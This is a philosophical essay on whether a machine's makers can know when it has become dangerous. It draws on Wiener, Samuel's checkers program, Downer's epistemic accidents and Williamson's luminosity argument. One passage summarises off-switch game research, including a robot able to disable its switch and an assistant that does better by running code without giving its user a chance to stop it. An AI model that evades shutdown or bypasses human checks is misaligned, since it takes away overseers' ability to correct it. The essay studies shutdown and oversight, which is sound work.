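# Does building a machine guarantee that its operators know when it has become dangerous?

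## Wiener's claim and what it denies

Norbert Wiener (1894–1964) was an American mathematician who taught at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology from 1919 and founded cybernetics, the study of control and communication in animals and machines. Its central idea is feedback, in which a system keeps measuring how far it is from its goal and correcting, as a driver, a thermostat or a hand reaching for a pencil does. Wiener had a lifelong interest in the limits of knowledge, which Technology and Society's *Norbert Wiener and the Counter-Tradition to the Dream of Mastery* (2017) traces back to "The Theory of Ignorance", an essay he wrote at age ten. In his last years he wrote a good deal about learning machines, which review their own results and change their settings to do better next time.

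Wiener discussed the dangers of learning machines in a chapter he added in 1961 to the second edition of *Cybernetics* (1948). He was thinking in particular that governments might let such a machine help decide when to start a nuclear war. He doubted the reassurance people kept offering him, that learning machines bring no new danger "because we can turn them off when we feel like it". To turn a machine off effectively, he replied, we need "information as to whether the danger point has come", and having made the machine "does not guarantee that we shall have the proper information".

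The reassurance predates 1961, and people still offer it. In a 1951 radio talk quoted in *The Off-Switch Game* (2016), Alan Turing mentioned turning off the power as a way to keep thinking machines subservient, but he still found the prospect of such machines worrying. *An Overview of Catastrophic AI Risks* (2023) answers a version that begins "Since humans program AIs", which treats our having made the machine as the reason we can stop it. In *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?*, Sienicki and Sienicki (2026) count "simply switch it off" as a common response. They agree that it often works, for instance when a model runs on known hardware that someone can disconnect, but point out that it assumes people can identify the danger in time.

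### The argument

Wiener's reply takes up a few lines of print. Laid out in steps, it runs:

1. To turn a machine off effectively, we need information that the danger point has come.
2. Having made the machine does not guarantee that we have this information.
3. So the ability to turn off a machine we have made does not guarantee our safety.

For Wiener, switching a machine off "effectively" means doing so because it has become dangerous, and early enough to help. Someone can switch a machine off for the night, or by accident, without knowing anything about its dangers.

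The conclusion follows only if some of the makers who lack the information have a working switch. If all of them lacked a switch too, the reassurance would still hold. Wiener's examples meet this requirement, as the bottle factory below shows.

The premise about information is easier to attack. Sienicki and Sienicki observe that automatic limits can act on a warning sign before any human understands the problem, and that some safeguards block a hazardous action without detecting anything. A boiler's relief valve, for example, opens at a set pressure whether or not the stoker has noticed a problem. An *interlock* is a device that automatically stops or blocks a machine when some condition is met. Interlocks refute Wiener's premise if it means that a person must recognize the danger at the moment it arises.

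They don't refute much, though. Whoever chose the pressure at which the valve opens had to know roughly what pressure makes a boiler dangerous. The designer needs that information beforehand, instead of the stoker needing it while the boiler is running. Wiener made nearly this point in *God and Golem, Inc.* (1964) about "failsafe" devices, which direct a breakdown into a harmless form (for example, a pump that empties itself of water when it might otherwise explode). He thought them legitimate and useful against a danger that people already understand, but of very little value against "a danger whose nature has not been already recognized".

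One could also do without the information by stopping the machine whether or not it is dangerous. That guarantees safety but means giving up the use of the machine. Anyone who wants to keep using it has to choose when to stop it, so timing matters again. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025), which lists open questions about an emergency stop for AI development, notes that the stop must come at the right time and that false alarms could be costly. The premise therefore needs a small qualification. Unless we are prepared to stop the machine regardless, either the operator must have the information when the danger comes or the designer must have had it earlier.

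### The two grounds

Wiener supports the premise about making with two observations. One is that a checkers program written by Arthur Samuel of IBM had learned to beat Samuel. Wiener explained in 1964 that a programmer who had foreseen all of the program's new habits should have had no trouble defeating it.

On its own, the checkers example proves less than Wiener wanted because, as he wrote himself, in checkers there is "no doubt whatever as to whether it has been won or lost". Samuel did not foresee what his program would do, but he could see that it had beaten him. Failing to predict a machine does not by itself keep an operator from knowing that he should switch it off. That happens only when he fails to notice what the machine has done.

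The gap can be narrowed by imagining a player who could tell whether any position was already lost against best play. He would never move into a lost position, so he would never lose a game that started level. A programmer who does lose such a game must therefore have moved into a lost position without recognising it, even if the result was plain twenty moves later. That is close to what Wiener needed, but his claim also requires that dangers outside the game resemble the middle of a game, where nothing marks the fatal move, more than they resemble its end. This is true of some machines but plainly not of others. Wiener thought it true of the gravest dangers, which he said "do not bear a label on their face".

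His other ground is speed. He wrote that digital machines work so fast that we have trouble perceiving the signs of danger and thinking them through. This ground is independent of the one about learning. A machine with a fixed program can act before the person watching it can respond, just as a driver can hit a wall before he manages to brake, and a machine that learns may surprise its maker even if it is slow.

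### The earlier version

Wiener had already made the case at greater length in a lecture to the American Association for the Advancement of Science on 27 December 1959, which *Science* published the following May as *Some Moral and Technical Consequences of Automation* (1960). There he challenges the belief behind the reassurance. The man in the street, he says, assumes that nothing can come out of a machine that nobody put into it, and concludes that people must always be able to interfere with a machine they made. Wiener wanted this attitude "rejected in its entirety".

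He also makes a concession in the lecture that is missing from the book. It may well be, he allows, that we cannot build a machine whose behaviour we are unable to understand "sooner or later". His objection is that later may be too late, since understanding can arrive long after the machine has finished its task. This puts a date on the knowledge in question. Write *k* for the moment at which the operator learns of the danger, *s* for the time it takes to stop the machine, and *h* for the moment at which the harm is done. A switch helps only if

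*k* + *s* < *h*.

Wiener grants that *k* comes eventually. What he denies is that having built the machine makes it come soon enough.

The lecture supports its argument with two illustrations, the first of them medical. A patient with locomotor ataxia may have perfectly good muscles and motor nerves and still be unable to stand, because he no longer senses what position his body is in or whether he is about to fall. Wiener compares this patient to people who have the power to change a machine's course but "lack information on which to base consideration of such an action". In 1948 he had explained that a person without this sense of position cannot pick up a pencil unless sight or some other substitute replaces it. Another source of information can therefore partly remedy the condition, and instruments might do the same for a machine's operators.

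The second illustration is a bottle factory whose owner has programmed it for maximum productivity. It makes bottles that nobody will buy, and the owner goes bankrupt before he learns that he should have stopped six months earlier. The machines work properly and slowly enough to watch, and he could have stopped them at any time in those six months. To know that he should, he needed to know that there was no market for the bottles, but he found that out only when unsold bottles had filled his warehouse.

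### How little the claim denies

Wiener denies that making a machine entails knowing when it has become dangerous. This claim is weak in the logician's sense, because it rules out very little. An entailment has no exceptions, so a single maker who had a working switch but didn't know the machine had become dangerous is enough to prove Wiener right, however many other makers did know.

Wiener's claim is only that building a machine does not by itself guarantee that its operators will know when it has become dangerous. This is consistent with operators usually knowing, as most people who run boilers, lifts and cars know well enough when to stop. It also doesn't rule out a guarantee, which might come from a sensor in the right place or a mathematical proof about the design, but somebody has to do that work in addition to building the machine.

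A claim this easy to prove settles little by itself. Wiener would be right even if makers failed to know that a machine had become dangerous only once in a billion hours of running, and then nobody would need to care. How much his claim matters depends on how often makers lack this knowledge, in which machines and why, which are empirical questions. Wiener sometimes made a stronger claim. In the 1960 article he wrote that learning machines "most definitely escape from the completely effective control" of their maker. The word "completely" makes this defensible, since the argument above does not show that the machines escape effective control altogether.

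### Knowing, being able and being willing

To stop a dangerous machine, a person must know that it is dangerous, be able to stop it, and be willing to. Wiener's argument is about knowing, but his favorite story on the subject, which he told in all three works, is about the ability to stop. In Goethe's poem "The Sorcerer's Apprentice", a boy enchants a broom to fetch water and cannot remember the charm that stops it. As the water rises, he knows exactly what is wrong but has no means of ending it, which makes him the reverse of the patient with ataxia.

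People may also be unwilling to act. In *Machines Smarter Than Men?*, a February 1964 interview in U.S. News & World Report, Wiener warned of people who leave matters to the machine out of an "unwillingness to make decisions", and he did not mind whether this was called laziness or cowardice. Sienicki and Sienicki describe a less blameworthy form, in which an organisation may keep the legal authority and physical access to shut a system down but hesitate because hospitals or banks have come to depend on it.

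Formal work on off switches first addressed whether people can turn a machine off. *The Off-Switch Game* models a human who can press a robot's switch and a robot that can disable it. Garber, Subramani and colleagues (2024) point out in *The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game* that almost all such analysis assumes the human sees everything relevant, and they drop that assumption. In one of their examples, only the human knows which version of an operating system her computer runs, and only her AI assistant knows which version a piece of code suits. Code for the older version does little damage on the wrong machine. On average the pair do better (a payoff of 7/4 against 1) if the assistant runs that code without giving her the chance to stop it. Knowing that a machine is dangerous is therefore a separate matter from being able to stop it, but the two are related. What the human doesn't know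 can affect whether she gets to use the switch, even when she and the assistant have the same goals.

### Terms, and the conditions for knowing

Wiener's "we" covers two parties who are often different people. The *maker* is the person or organisation that designs and builds the machine, or trains it if it learns. The *operator* is the person who runs it and could stop it. The *danger threshold*, which Wiener called the danger point, is the limit beyond which a machine's state, behaviour or ability can cause serious harm.

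Operators rarely see a danger threshold directly. They read an *indicator*, a displayed quantity such as the pressure on a gauge, and infer the state of the machine from it. An *alarm* is a signal that switches on when an indicator passes a set value. Because the alarm responds to the indicator while the harm depends on the machine, the alarm can fail to sound when the machine crosses the danger threshold (a *miss*) or sound when the machine has not crossed it (a *false alarm*).

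An operator who depends on instruments can count on knowing that the machine has crossed its danger threshold only under these conditions:

1. Somebody knows where the limit lies. If the maker has put it at the wrong pressure, a flawless alarm will still sound too late.
2. The crossing shows in the machine's outputs. When a safe state and a dangerous one produce the same outputs, no reading of those outputs will tell them apart.
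3. The instruments report it truly. A gauge can stick, or it can measure something that usually goes along with the danger and this time does not.
4. The operator can believe the alarm. After a week of bells ringing for nothing, he has some reason to ignore the next one.
5. Someone notices in time, which means early enough to stop the machine before the harm is done.
6. What the maker knows reaches the operator. The limit, the known faults and the meaning of the gauges usually start out with the maker, and an operator who never hears of them is no better placed than if nobody knew.

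## What a maker knows by having made the machine

The belief that Wiener wanted rejected is a popular form of an old idea in philosophy, that people know best what they have made themselves. *Maker's knowledge* is the knowledge someone supposedly has of a thing by having made it. Thomas Hobbes relied on this idea in 1656, in the dedication to his *Six Lessons to the Professors of the Mathematics*. He argued that we can prove things in geometry because we draw the figures ourselves, and in politics because we make the commonwealth ourselves. We did not make natural bodies, so in physics we can only reason from effects back to possible causes. In 1710 the Neapolitan philosopher Giambattista Vico turned the idea into a general principle. He wrote that the true and the made are interchangeable, so to know a thing fully one must have put it together. On this view, God knows nature because he made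 it, and people know mathematics because they invented its points and numbers.

Hobbes and Vico both attached conditions that most people leave out. Hobbes's geometer still has to "deduce the consequences of his own operation". He can draw a triangle without knowing what its angles add up to, and he needs a proof to find out. Vico's principle covers only what the maker has made entirely, including the materials. A boilermaker did not make iron, so Vico would have counted the strength of a boiler plate as physics, which he thought only God knows fully. By his standard, the maker of a physical machine has maker's knowledge of little more than the drawings.

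A computer program is a better candidate. Like a figure in geometry, it consists of rules that its author laid down, and its author can read every line. Charles Babbage, the English mathematician who designed the first automatic calculating engines, used to give a demonstration that shows how good this knowledge can be. *Intention Is All You Need* (2024) describes how he set his Difference Engine to count 1, 2, 3 and so on, and explained a miracle as a shift in the program. The audience could not have learned that the rule was about to change by watching the engine add one, however long they watched, but Babbage knew because he had arranged the change.

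Ada Lovelace applied a similar thought to Babbage's later design, the Analytical Engine, in the notes she published on it in 1843. The engine, she wrote, "has no pretensions whatever to originate anything", and can do whatever we know how to order it to perform. She wanted to damp down exaggerated expectations and was not discussing danger. But her remark is just what someone who trusts in the off switch needs. Put as strongly as possible, the case for maker's knowledge of a program runs:

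1. What a program does follows entirely from the instructions in it.
2. The programmer wrote those instructions.
3. People know what they themselves have written.
4. So the programmer knows what the program will do, including whether and when it will do harm.

### Samuel's reply to Wiener

Arthur Samuel, whose checkers program Wiener had used as evidence, answered him in *Science* on 16 September 1960. Today in Science History's *Arthur L. Samuel Quotes* contains the core of the reply. "A machine is not a genie," Samuel wrote. He argued that it does not work by magic, that it has no will, and that, apart from infrequent malfunctions, nothing comes out of it that someone has not put in. Pessimists Archive's *The Original AI Doomer* records that he added "Wiener to the contrary" to this last claim.

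He then argued that the machine's apparent intentions are either the programmer's own, specified in advance, or subsidiary ones that the machine derives from them by rules the programmer also specified. The machine, he said, can do nothing until someone has instructed it how to proceed. He concluded that anyone who thinks otherwise must either believe in magic or believe that human will is an illusion and people are as mechanical as machines.

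Some of this does not address Wiener's argument. He had brought up genies because magic in such tales tends to grant wishes literally. In one of his examples, W. W. Jacobs's story "The Monkey's Paw", a father wishes for £200 and gets exactly that sum from the factory whose machinery has killed his son. In a 1949 draft for the *New York Times*, which Pessimists Archive quotes, Wiener had predicted that machines would do what we ask "and not what we ought to ask them to do". So the two men agreed that machines follow instructions, but Wiener feared what would happen when they did.

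The exception for malfunctions also weakens Samuel's argument more than he seems to have noticed. Machines commonly become dangerous through faults such as a cracked plate or a burnt-out valve, and nobody learns of such a fault by having built the machine. This is as true of machines with fixed programs as of machines that learn.

Samuel did not change his mind. The abstract of Samuel (1962), in *Artificial Intelligence*, begins by calling the field "neither a myth nor a threat to man". In March 1981 he sent the mathematician P. R. Masani comments on Wiener's early paper "The Future of Automatic Machinery". Samuel (1981) praised the paper as level-headed but wrote that Wiener had later developed "an almost paranoid obsession with the dangers of automation". He thought it ironic that Wiener had not lived to see his fears turn out "largely unjustified". In a harsher line in his drafts, he accused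 Wiener's followers of blaming the computer for human failings. He told Masani that disagreeing with Wiener so much had made it very difficult to write a satisfactory review.

These comments are a judgment about how computers had turned out by 1981. Even if that judgment was right, it is little evidence of whether the makers would have known if things had gone badly. Samuel also quotes the early Wiener's conclusion that the dangers of machines do not come from an independent will but are "merely those of a material embodiment of our own stupidities and shortcomings", and he calls it still valid. But people don't usually recognize their own stupidities while they are committing them. A programmer who knew he had made a mistake would correct it. If the danger in a machine is its maker's mistake, it is the part of the machine he is least likely to know about.

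### The checkers program

Samuel's account of the program, published in the *IBM Journal* in July 1959, lets us check how much he knew. He wanted the machine to improve without his feeding it expert play, so he resisted the temptation to give it standard openings. The program looks between three and twenty moves ahead and scores every position it reaches. It then works backwards, assuming that each side always picks its best move, and plays the move that leads to the best score it can force.

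The score comes from a formula, which one can write as

*V* = *P* + *w*₁*f*₁ + *w*₂*f*₂ + … + *w*₁₆*f*₁₆.

Here *P* is the advantage in pieces, with a king worth one and a half ordinary men. Each *f* measures how far one side is ahead on some feature of the position, such as the number of kings it has in the centre, and each *w* is the weight given to that feature. Samuel fixed *P* himself. The program selected the other sixteen terms from a list of 38 that he had drawn up, and set how much each one counted and whether it counted for or against a position.

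The program learned the weights by comparing scores it had computed at different times. Suppose the formula scored a position at +4, and one move later the program looked ahead and computed a score of +10. Samuel called the difference, here +6, *delta*. He reasoned that looking ahead makes even a crude formula more reliable, so the later score was probably more accurate. On that reasoning, a positive delta meant that the formula had underrated the earlier position and should give more weight to the terms that had raised its score. For each term, the program kept a running correlation between the sign of the term's contribution and the sign of delta. The higher the correlation, the larger the weight, and a negative correlation reversed the term's sign. The term with the lowest correlation after a move got a mark, and in the first tests a term with eight marks went to the back of a reserve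 list and another term replaced it.

Much of the program's practice came from games between two versions of itself, Alpha and Beta. Alpha adjusted its formula after every move, while Beta kept the same one for a whole game. When Alpha won, Beta took over Alpha's formula. After Alpha had lost about three times, the program set Alpha's largest weight to zero, in case the learning had got stuck. Samuel reported that a computer could learn to play better than the person who wrote the program in eight or ten hours of machine time.

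Before his program began learning, Samuel knew the rules of checkers, the goal, the value of having more pieces, the list of features and the learning procedure. He did not know the weights, or even which features were good to have and which were bad. He described the list as redundant and incomplete. He had tried and failed to define some of the ideas that experts seemed to use, and had found a few useful features more or less by accident.

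Samuel also did not know how his procedure would behave. In the first series of 28 games, at least twenty different terms held the top weight, and two returned to the top with their signs reversed. Bad play by the opponent often fooled the program. Samuel made changes and ran a second series, and after thirteen or fourteen games it became clear that many terms had started with the wrong sign. By the end of 42 games, the program had made 1,039 sets of adjustments. The heaviest weight was then 2¹⁸ and the twelfth heaviest was 2⁴. The heaviest belonged to a term that combined mobility with control of the centre, and it counted against a position.

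One detail of the second series is awkward for the claim that nothing comes out except what someone put in. Samuel mentions that for part of the tests, a programming error had disabled the step in which Beta takes over Alpha's formula. The computer was running the code as written, so this was not a malfunction. Someone had put the error in, presumably without knowing it, since the tests went ahead.

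Samuel also foresaw a problem by thinking about his design. Because the procedure favours a formula whose present score agrees with its later score, a formula that merely counted the squares on the board would look perfect, as that number never changes. He noted that the fixed term for pieces rules this out. This is maker's knowledge of the kind Hobbes described, but Samuel had to work out the consequence to get it, because writing the program had not been enough.

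### How strong the program was

The program had a greater reputation than it deserved. The University of Alberta's *Arthur Samuel's Legacy* reproduces an account by Jonathan Schaeffer, who led the development of Chinook, a much stronger checkers program. In 1962 Samuel's program beat Robert Nealey, whom IBM billed as a former Connecticut champion and one of the country's foremost players. Nealey did not win the state title until 1966. He lost the game after moving the last man guarding his back row, which let the program get a king. In a rematch by post the following year, Nealey won one game and drew five. In 1966 the program played four games against each of the two contenders for the world championship and lost all eight rather easily.

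Samuel's 1959 descriptions of his checkers program were modest. He reported that people had called the version that adjusted weights "a better-than-average player", and after 28 games it still could not win with two kings against one in a double corner. Wiener was right in 1960 that such a machine could be markedly better than its programmer, but Samuel can't have been a very good player.

This makes Wiener's argument less dramatic but hardly weakens it. He needed a program that did things its maker could not foresee, and a mediocre player with sixteen adjustable weights was enough.

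### From unforeseen moves to unnoticed danger

Just as Samuel could see that his program had beaten him, he noticed most of its other surprises in time to do something about them. He saw the weights jumping about, he saw the program fail in simple endings, and he could restore an earlier set of weights by hand when the learning went wrong. In his 1960 article Wiener wrote that the loss of "an effective understanding of many of the stages" by which a machine reaches its conclusions is highly relevant to foreseeing undesired consequences. Relevant it is, but the step from there to a danger that nobody notices in time needs another premise:

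*Some of the things that the machine does unforeseen are dangerous, and nothing that the people in charge can recognise at the time marks them as dangerous until it is too late to stop the machine.*

The game that made the program famous is evidence that the corresponding premise is true within checkers. On its twenty-fifth move against Nealey, the program moved a man off its back row. Samuel, annotating the game for publication, called this a master stroke and said a win was now certain. According to Schaeffer, it was a terrible blunder that gave Nealey the chance to get a king and draw. Nealey missed his chance, and wrote afterwards that the machine had played the ending "without one misstep". Schaeffer, writing in 1997, believed that nobody had pointed out the mistake in print before.

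The maker of the program misread what it had done, even with the finished game in front of him and no time limit, and so did his opponent. This shows that an observer can see every move, know every rule and still not recognise a decisive mistake. Their misreading was harmless, though, and a stronger player might have caught the mistake. We also can't safely infer much about reactors or aircraft from one game of checkers.

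### Design, state and consequences

The argument that whoever makes a machine must know it sounds convincing partly because "knowing the machine" can mean three things. A person may know its design, meaning its parts and the rules by which they work; its present state, such as the current pressure in a boiler or the current weights in a formula; or its consequences, meaning what it will go on to do. Making a machine gives the maker knowledge of its design, at least if the maker has made no mistakes, but knowing its present state or its consequences takes more than having made it.

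If *s* is the state of the machine at some moment, *u* the input it receives and *F* its design, then the next state is

*s*′ = *F*(*s*, *u*).

Someone who knows only *F* cannot work out the machine's present state, because that state depends on everything the machine has taken in since it started. Samuel's weights depended on the games his program had played, and he had the program print its twelve leading terms at frequent intervals so that he could find out what the weights were. This worked well, but he learned the weights from the print-out, not from having made the program. A visitor with the same print-out and the same explanation of the terms would have known them just as well.

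If someone knows a machine's rules, its starting state and all its inputs so far, its present state follows, as does every later state for which he knows the inputs. He may still not know what those states are, just as a student can know the axioms of geometry without knowing all the theorems. The rules of checkers, for example, fit on a page and determine the result of perfect play from any position. Yet Samuel estimated that exploring the whole game would involve some 10⁴⁰ choices of move and take 10²¹ centuries, even at three choices per billionth of a second. Only in 2007 did Schaeffer and his colleagues prove, without exploring the whole game, that perfect play on both sides ends in a draw. Some questions about programs have no general method of finding the answer, even a slow one.

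Turing had made this point against Lovelace ten years before Samuel's reply, remarking in *Computing Machinery and Intelligence* (1950) that machines often took him by surprise. He traced the contrary view to the assumption that anyone who has a fact in mind immediately sees all its consequences, a fallacy to which he thought philosophers and mathematicians especially prone. *Creative Computing* (1977) reprinted a passage on artificial intelligence that takes the same position from inside the field. The passage says that if a computer ever thinks, learns or creates, it will do so by virtue of a program, but that the programmer cannot accurately predict what that program will do. These claims are consistent, and the argument for maker's knowledge fails because it infers "I know what will come of them" from "these are my instructions."

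Turing also proposed educating a machine much as one educates a child, and remarked that its teacher will often be "very largely ignorant of quite what is going on inside". The teacher may still be able to predict the pupil's behaviour to some extent. Samuel was in nearly the opposite position, as he could read his program's weights off a sheet of paper but could not tell what move it would make. A maker can therefore know a machine's internal state without being able to predict its behaviour, or the reverse.

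Samuel could read his program's print-out because of how he had chosen to build the program. In 1959 he distinguished between training a randomly connected network by reward and punishment and building a highly organised system that can learn only certain specific things. He chose the second approach, which he considered much more efficient, so each weight in his program belonged to a feature of the board that he had defined. Today's large AI models are closer to the first. Their makers can also print out every weight, but no one has defined what most of them stand for. Turing's description of the ignorant teacher fits these makers much better than it fits Samuel.

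### Epistemic opacity

The philosopher of science Paul Humphreys defined this kind of ignorance in a 2009 article on computer simulation. A process is *epistemically opaque* to a person at a given time if the person does not know all of its epistemically relevant elements at that time. It is *essentially* opaque if, given the person's nature, they could not come to know them all.

Samuel's timings allow a rough estimate of how opaque his program was. The computer took 7.5 milliseconds to score one position with sixteen terms, and he usually allowed it about 30 seconds for a move, so it could score at most 4,000 positions. A person who needed a minute for each would take about 67 hours to check a single move. Samuel could therefore have followed any one move in full, so the program was perhaps not inherently opaque to him. But it was opaque while it was playing, and a check that finished almost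 three days after the move would come too late for him to turn the machine off.

One could object that the definition is too strict, since it counts a process as opaque to anyone who is missing a single relevant element. By that standard, lifts and aspirin are opaque to nearly everyone who relies on them. Juan Durán and Nico Formanek, in *Grounds for Trust* (2018), argue that a person can be justified in trusting the results of an opaque process if the process is reliable, and that testing and a good track record can be evidence of reliability. If they are right, an operator can know whether a machine is safe without following its inner workings. This seems correct, so opacity alone doesn't prove Wiener's point, and neither do the lost games of checkers. But a track record is evidence about the kinds of cases that someone has been able to check, and it helps much less with a danger the machine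 has never produced. The operator also gets this knowledge from testing the machine rather than from making it, so a careful stranger could have it while the maker did not.

### What remains of Samuel's reply

Much of his argument holds. His program had no will and there was nothing magical about it. Everything it did came from the code, the hardware and the games it had played. He was also right that the programmer sets the goal. He chose the scoring term for pieces himself, and the program could not change it by learning. He pointed out that reversing the term's sign would have produced a program that got better and better at give-away checkers, where the aim is to lose. However long it practised, the program he built would never have started playing to lose. This limited how far it could escape his control, and he knew about the limit because he had built it in.

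The claim about subsidiary intentions is weaker. The program derived its weights by rules Samuel had specified, and he was responsible for the result. But he had never thought of counting that combination of mobility and centre control so heavily against a position. One can call this weighting his intention, but only in a sense that allows people to intend things they may not know about until they look them up.

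His dilemma between magic and the denial of free will omits a third option, that the calculation was too long for its author to do in his head.

Samuel's remaining claim is that nothing comes out of the machine that has not been put in. If "put in" means that the program and its inputs caused the output, the claim is true, and Wiener had no need to deny it. If it means that the programmer knew what he was putting in, Samuel's own paper refutes it, because it reports wrong signs and an unnoticed programming error. People who rely on being able to turn the machine off need the programmer to have known what he put in, but Samuel gave grounds only for believing that the program and its inputs caused the output.

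## What a danger threshold is and whether its crossing can be known at once

If people can build a machine without knowing when it will become dangerous, somebody has to find out where the danger begins and then watch for it. How hard this is depends on what kind of limit the machine has.

The simplest kind of danger threshold is a physical limit, such as the pressure at which a boiler bursts. Boilers of the same build burst at roughly the same pressure, so an operator who knows that pressure can tell from the gauge how close the boiler is to bursting.

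A machine can also become dangerous by losing its stability. A ship with too much weight high up may float upright until a small wave rolls it over. The same ship would have swung back if its cargo had been lower. The loading changes how the ship responds to a push, but in calm water an instrument that displayed only the ship's angle would read zero on both sides of the threshold.

Other limits depend on the surroundings. The sociologist John Downer (2019), in *On Ignorance and Apocalypse*, describes a bacterium that a German company altered in the 1990s so that it would turn plant waste into alcohol and leave a sludge for use as fertiliser. Researchers in Oregon mixed the sludge, with the live bacteria in it, into soil where wheat was growing, and within two weeks the wheat had died. The bacteria had done their damage by interacting with other organisms in the soil, so a test in sterile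 soil would not have revealed it. (How close the product came to release is disputed. The lead researcher later withdrew her claim that American regulators had formally approved field trials.)

Write *x* for the state of a machine and *L*(*e*) for the limit that applies in surroundings *e*. The machine is dangerous when

*x* > *L*(*e*).

The threshold can be crossed either because *x* rises past the limit or because the surroundings change and the limit drops below *x*. The machine's instruments mostly measure *x*, so they may show no change when the limit drops. AI developers also use capability thresholds, which concern what a model can do.

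### A limit that nobody knew

On 28 April 1988, Aloha Airlines flight 243, a Boeing 737 carrying 95 people, had just levelled off at 24,000 feet between two Hawaiian islands when about 18 feet of its cabin roof tore away. The rush of air swept a flight attendant out of the plane, killing her, and eight people suffered serious injuries. The pilots managed to land.

*Anatomy of a Disaster* (Downer, 2010) explains why this was not supposed to be possible. Boeing's designers had divided the metal skin into ten-inch panels bordered by reinforcing strips called tear straps. A crack that reached a strap should have changed direction, causing a single panel to flap open and let the air out gently. The design allowed for a rupture of up to 40 inches. Boeing expected broken engine blades to cause the worst ruptures, so it tested the design by driving two 15-inch blades through a pressurised section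 of fuselage. The holes stayed under 40 inches and the skin flapped as intended.

Boeing also tested for metal fatigue, the cracking that comes from repeated loading. It pressurised and depressurised half a fuselage section 150,000 times, twice the number of flights it was designing for, and found no major cracks. Engineers knew that tiny cracks could form around rivet holes, but they believed that none could grow from an undetectable size to 40 inches between inspections.

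That assumption failed because the cracks did not have to grow far before they joined up. On early 737s, glue was meant to carry the load where sheets of skin overlapped. Where the glue had bonded badly, salt water got in, corroded the metal and forced the sheets apart, which shifted the load to the rivets. Small cracks then formed at many neighbouring rivet holes in the same row, and when they eventually joined, they quickly formed one crack too long for the tear straps to stop. The test section had been new, properly glued and dry, whereas the Aloha aircraft dated from 1969 and had spent years in warm sea air. The aircraft failed after 89,680 flights, far short of the 150,000 cycles the test section had survived.

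The engineers had considered the length of a single crack, but the danger also depended on how many short cracks lay in a line. Their mistake also removed one chance of finding the damage. The FAA, the American aviation regulator, reports in its account of the accident, *Boeing 737-200*, that a programme of extra inspections for older 737s left out the thin fuselage skin. Its planners assumed that any serious damage there would be obvious because the skin would flap open. Several tests and the fleet's record had seemed to confirm this.

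Downer calls such events *epistemic accidents*, meaning accidents that happen because a technological assumption turns out to be false, even though people had reasonable grounds for holding it. He argues that testing cannot rule these accidents out. Indefinitely many factors might affect how a machine behaves, and a test can reproduce only some of them, so engineers have to decide which ones matter. If they get this wrong when they design the machine, they are likely to make the same mistake when they test it. The Fukushima nuclear plant's flood defences performed as designed in 2011, but the designers had underestimated the largest possible tsunami, and the regulators' models relied on the same belief about earthquakes.

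Downer contrasts these epistemic accidents with the "normal accidents" of the sociologist Charles Perrow, in which trivial faults combine by a very unlikely coincidence that will probably never happen again. A false belief about metal is built into every aircraft of the same design, so an epistemic accident is likely to recur until somebody works out the cause. Two de Havilland Comets broke up in the air within three months of each other in 1954, most likely for the same reason. After flight 243, engineers revised their understanding of fatigue, and Downer wrote in 2010 that there had never been another accident like it. In his later book, *Rational Accidents*, he argues that near-perfect reliability ought to be impossible, given the limits of tests and models. He argued in 2010 that airliners are so reliable because their makers change designs slowly and have learned from decades of crashes.

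### Was it really unforeseeable?

Downer's main example may not belong in his category. The National Transportation Safety Board, which investigated the accident, blamed Aloha's maintenance programme. In a letter to the airline's president, the NTSB (1989) said that Aloha had enough information about the joints to have found and repaired the damage. In 1972 Boeing had issued a bulletin about inspecting the joints, which it upgraded to an alert in 1987. Aloha had already found a 7.5-inch crack along the same joint on another of its 737s. It also knew that its aircraft flew in corrosive air and made about three flights for every hour in service, twice the rate Boeing had planned for.

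A passenger boarding Aloha flight 243 noticed a crack in the fuselage but didn't mention it to the crew. When inspectors examined the aircraft five months before the accident, another joint had cracks roughly 0.09 to 0.13 inches long. Aloha's equipment could reliably find cracks longer than 0.08 inches, so the inspectors either didn't use it there or used it badly. The Los Angeles Times' *Probers Blame Aloha Airline in Fatal Accident* reported that one board member dissented, thinking that responsibility should be spread across the whole airline system rather than placed on Aloha.

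Downer replies that any single example can be disputed and that his argument doesn't depend on this one. He argues that epistemic accidents must exist because some accidents result from false beliefs, and even the best-founded beliefs about machines are somewhat uncertain. This doesn't quite follow, because both premises could be true even if every belief that caused an accident was careless and the well-founded beliefs, though uncertain, all happened to be correct. That is very unlikely given how many machines there are, but ruling it out requires examples, and those are disputed.

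The board's evidence and Downer's account can be reconciled. The evidence shows that Aloha could have found the cracks, but not that anyone understood how easily those cracks could keep the tear straps from working. The FAA similarly writes that people widely knew about the corrosion and cracking but did not fully understand the implications. So the maker, the regulator and the operator were all wrong about where the danger began. The accident was still avoidable, because repairing the joints would have kept an airline safe even if it never learned where the limit was.

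Not knowing the limit is also less serious when a machine has strength to spare. *Demonstrating damage tolerance of composite airframes*, an engineering paper in NASA's archive, notes that the design should have kept the damage below about 40 inches and did not originally account for this pattern of cracking. It still treats the flight, which landed safely, as a very strong argument for building aircraft to tolerate damage.

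### Williamson's argument

Even a careful observer who knows exactly where the limit lies may not know at once when a machine crosses it. The philosopher Timothy Williamson published an argument in 2000 that suggests this. It concerns what people can know about their own minds. He calls a condition *luminous* if, whenever it holds, one is in a position to know that it holds. Feeling cold looks like a good candidate, since it seems strange to say that someone feels cold but can't know it.

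Williamson imagines a man who feels freezing at dawn, warms up very gradually and feels hot by noon. He keeps asking himself whether he feels cold. Berker (2008), in *Luminosity Regained*, sets out the argument by dividing the morning into steps of a millisecond, over which the man notices no change in how he feels. It runs:

1. Suppose that feeling cold is luminous. Then whenever the man feels cold, he knows that he does.
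2. If he knows at one moment that he feels cold, he still feels cold a millisecond later.
3. He feels cold at dawn.
4. So he knows at dawn that he feels cold, and therefore still feels cold a millisecond later. He then knows that too, and so on through the morning.
5. So he feels cold at noon, which is false.

A six-hour morning contains 21.6 million such steps, but each uses only the first two premises. One of those premises must therefore be false, and Williamson rejects the first.

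He keeps the other one because knowledge needs a margin for error. A millisecond later, the man is almost exactly as confident that he feels cold, for almost exactly the same reasons. If he had stopped feeling cold by then, his confidence would be mistaken, and his belief a millisecond earlier would have been true only by luck, which isn't knowledge. So at the last moment when the man feels cold, he is not in a position to know that he does.

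The argument partly resembles the old puzzle about the heap of sand, in which taking away one grain never seems to turn a heap into something else. But its premise is narrower, because it says that someone who *knows* he feels cold will still feel cold a millisecond later, and doesn't say this of everyone who feels cold. Many philosophers still distrust the premise. Amia Srinivasan's *Are We Luminous* lists nine works that attack it, often on the ground that it tacitly relies on the kind of assumptions that generate the heap puzzle, and then defends Williamson against them.

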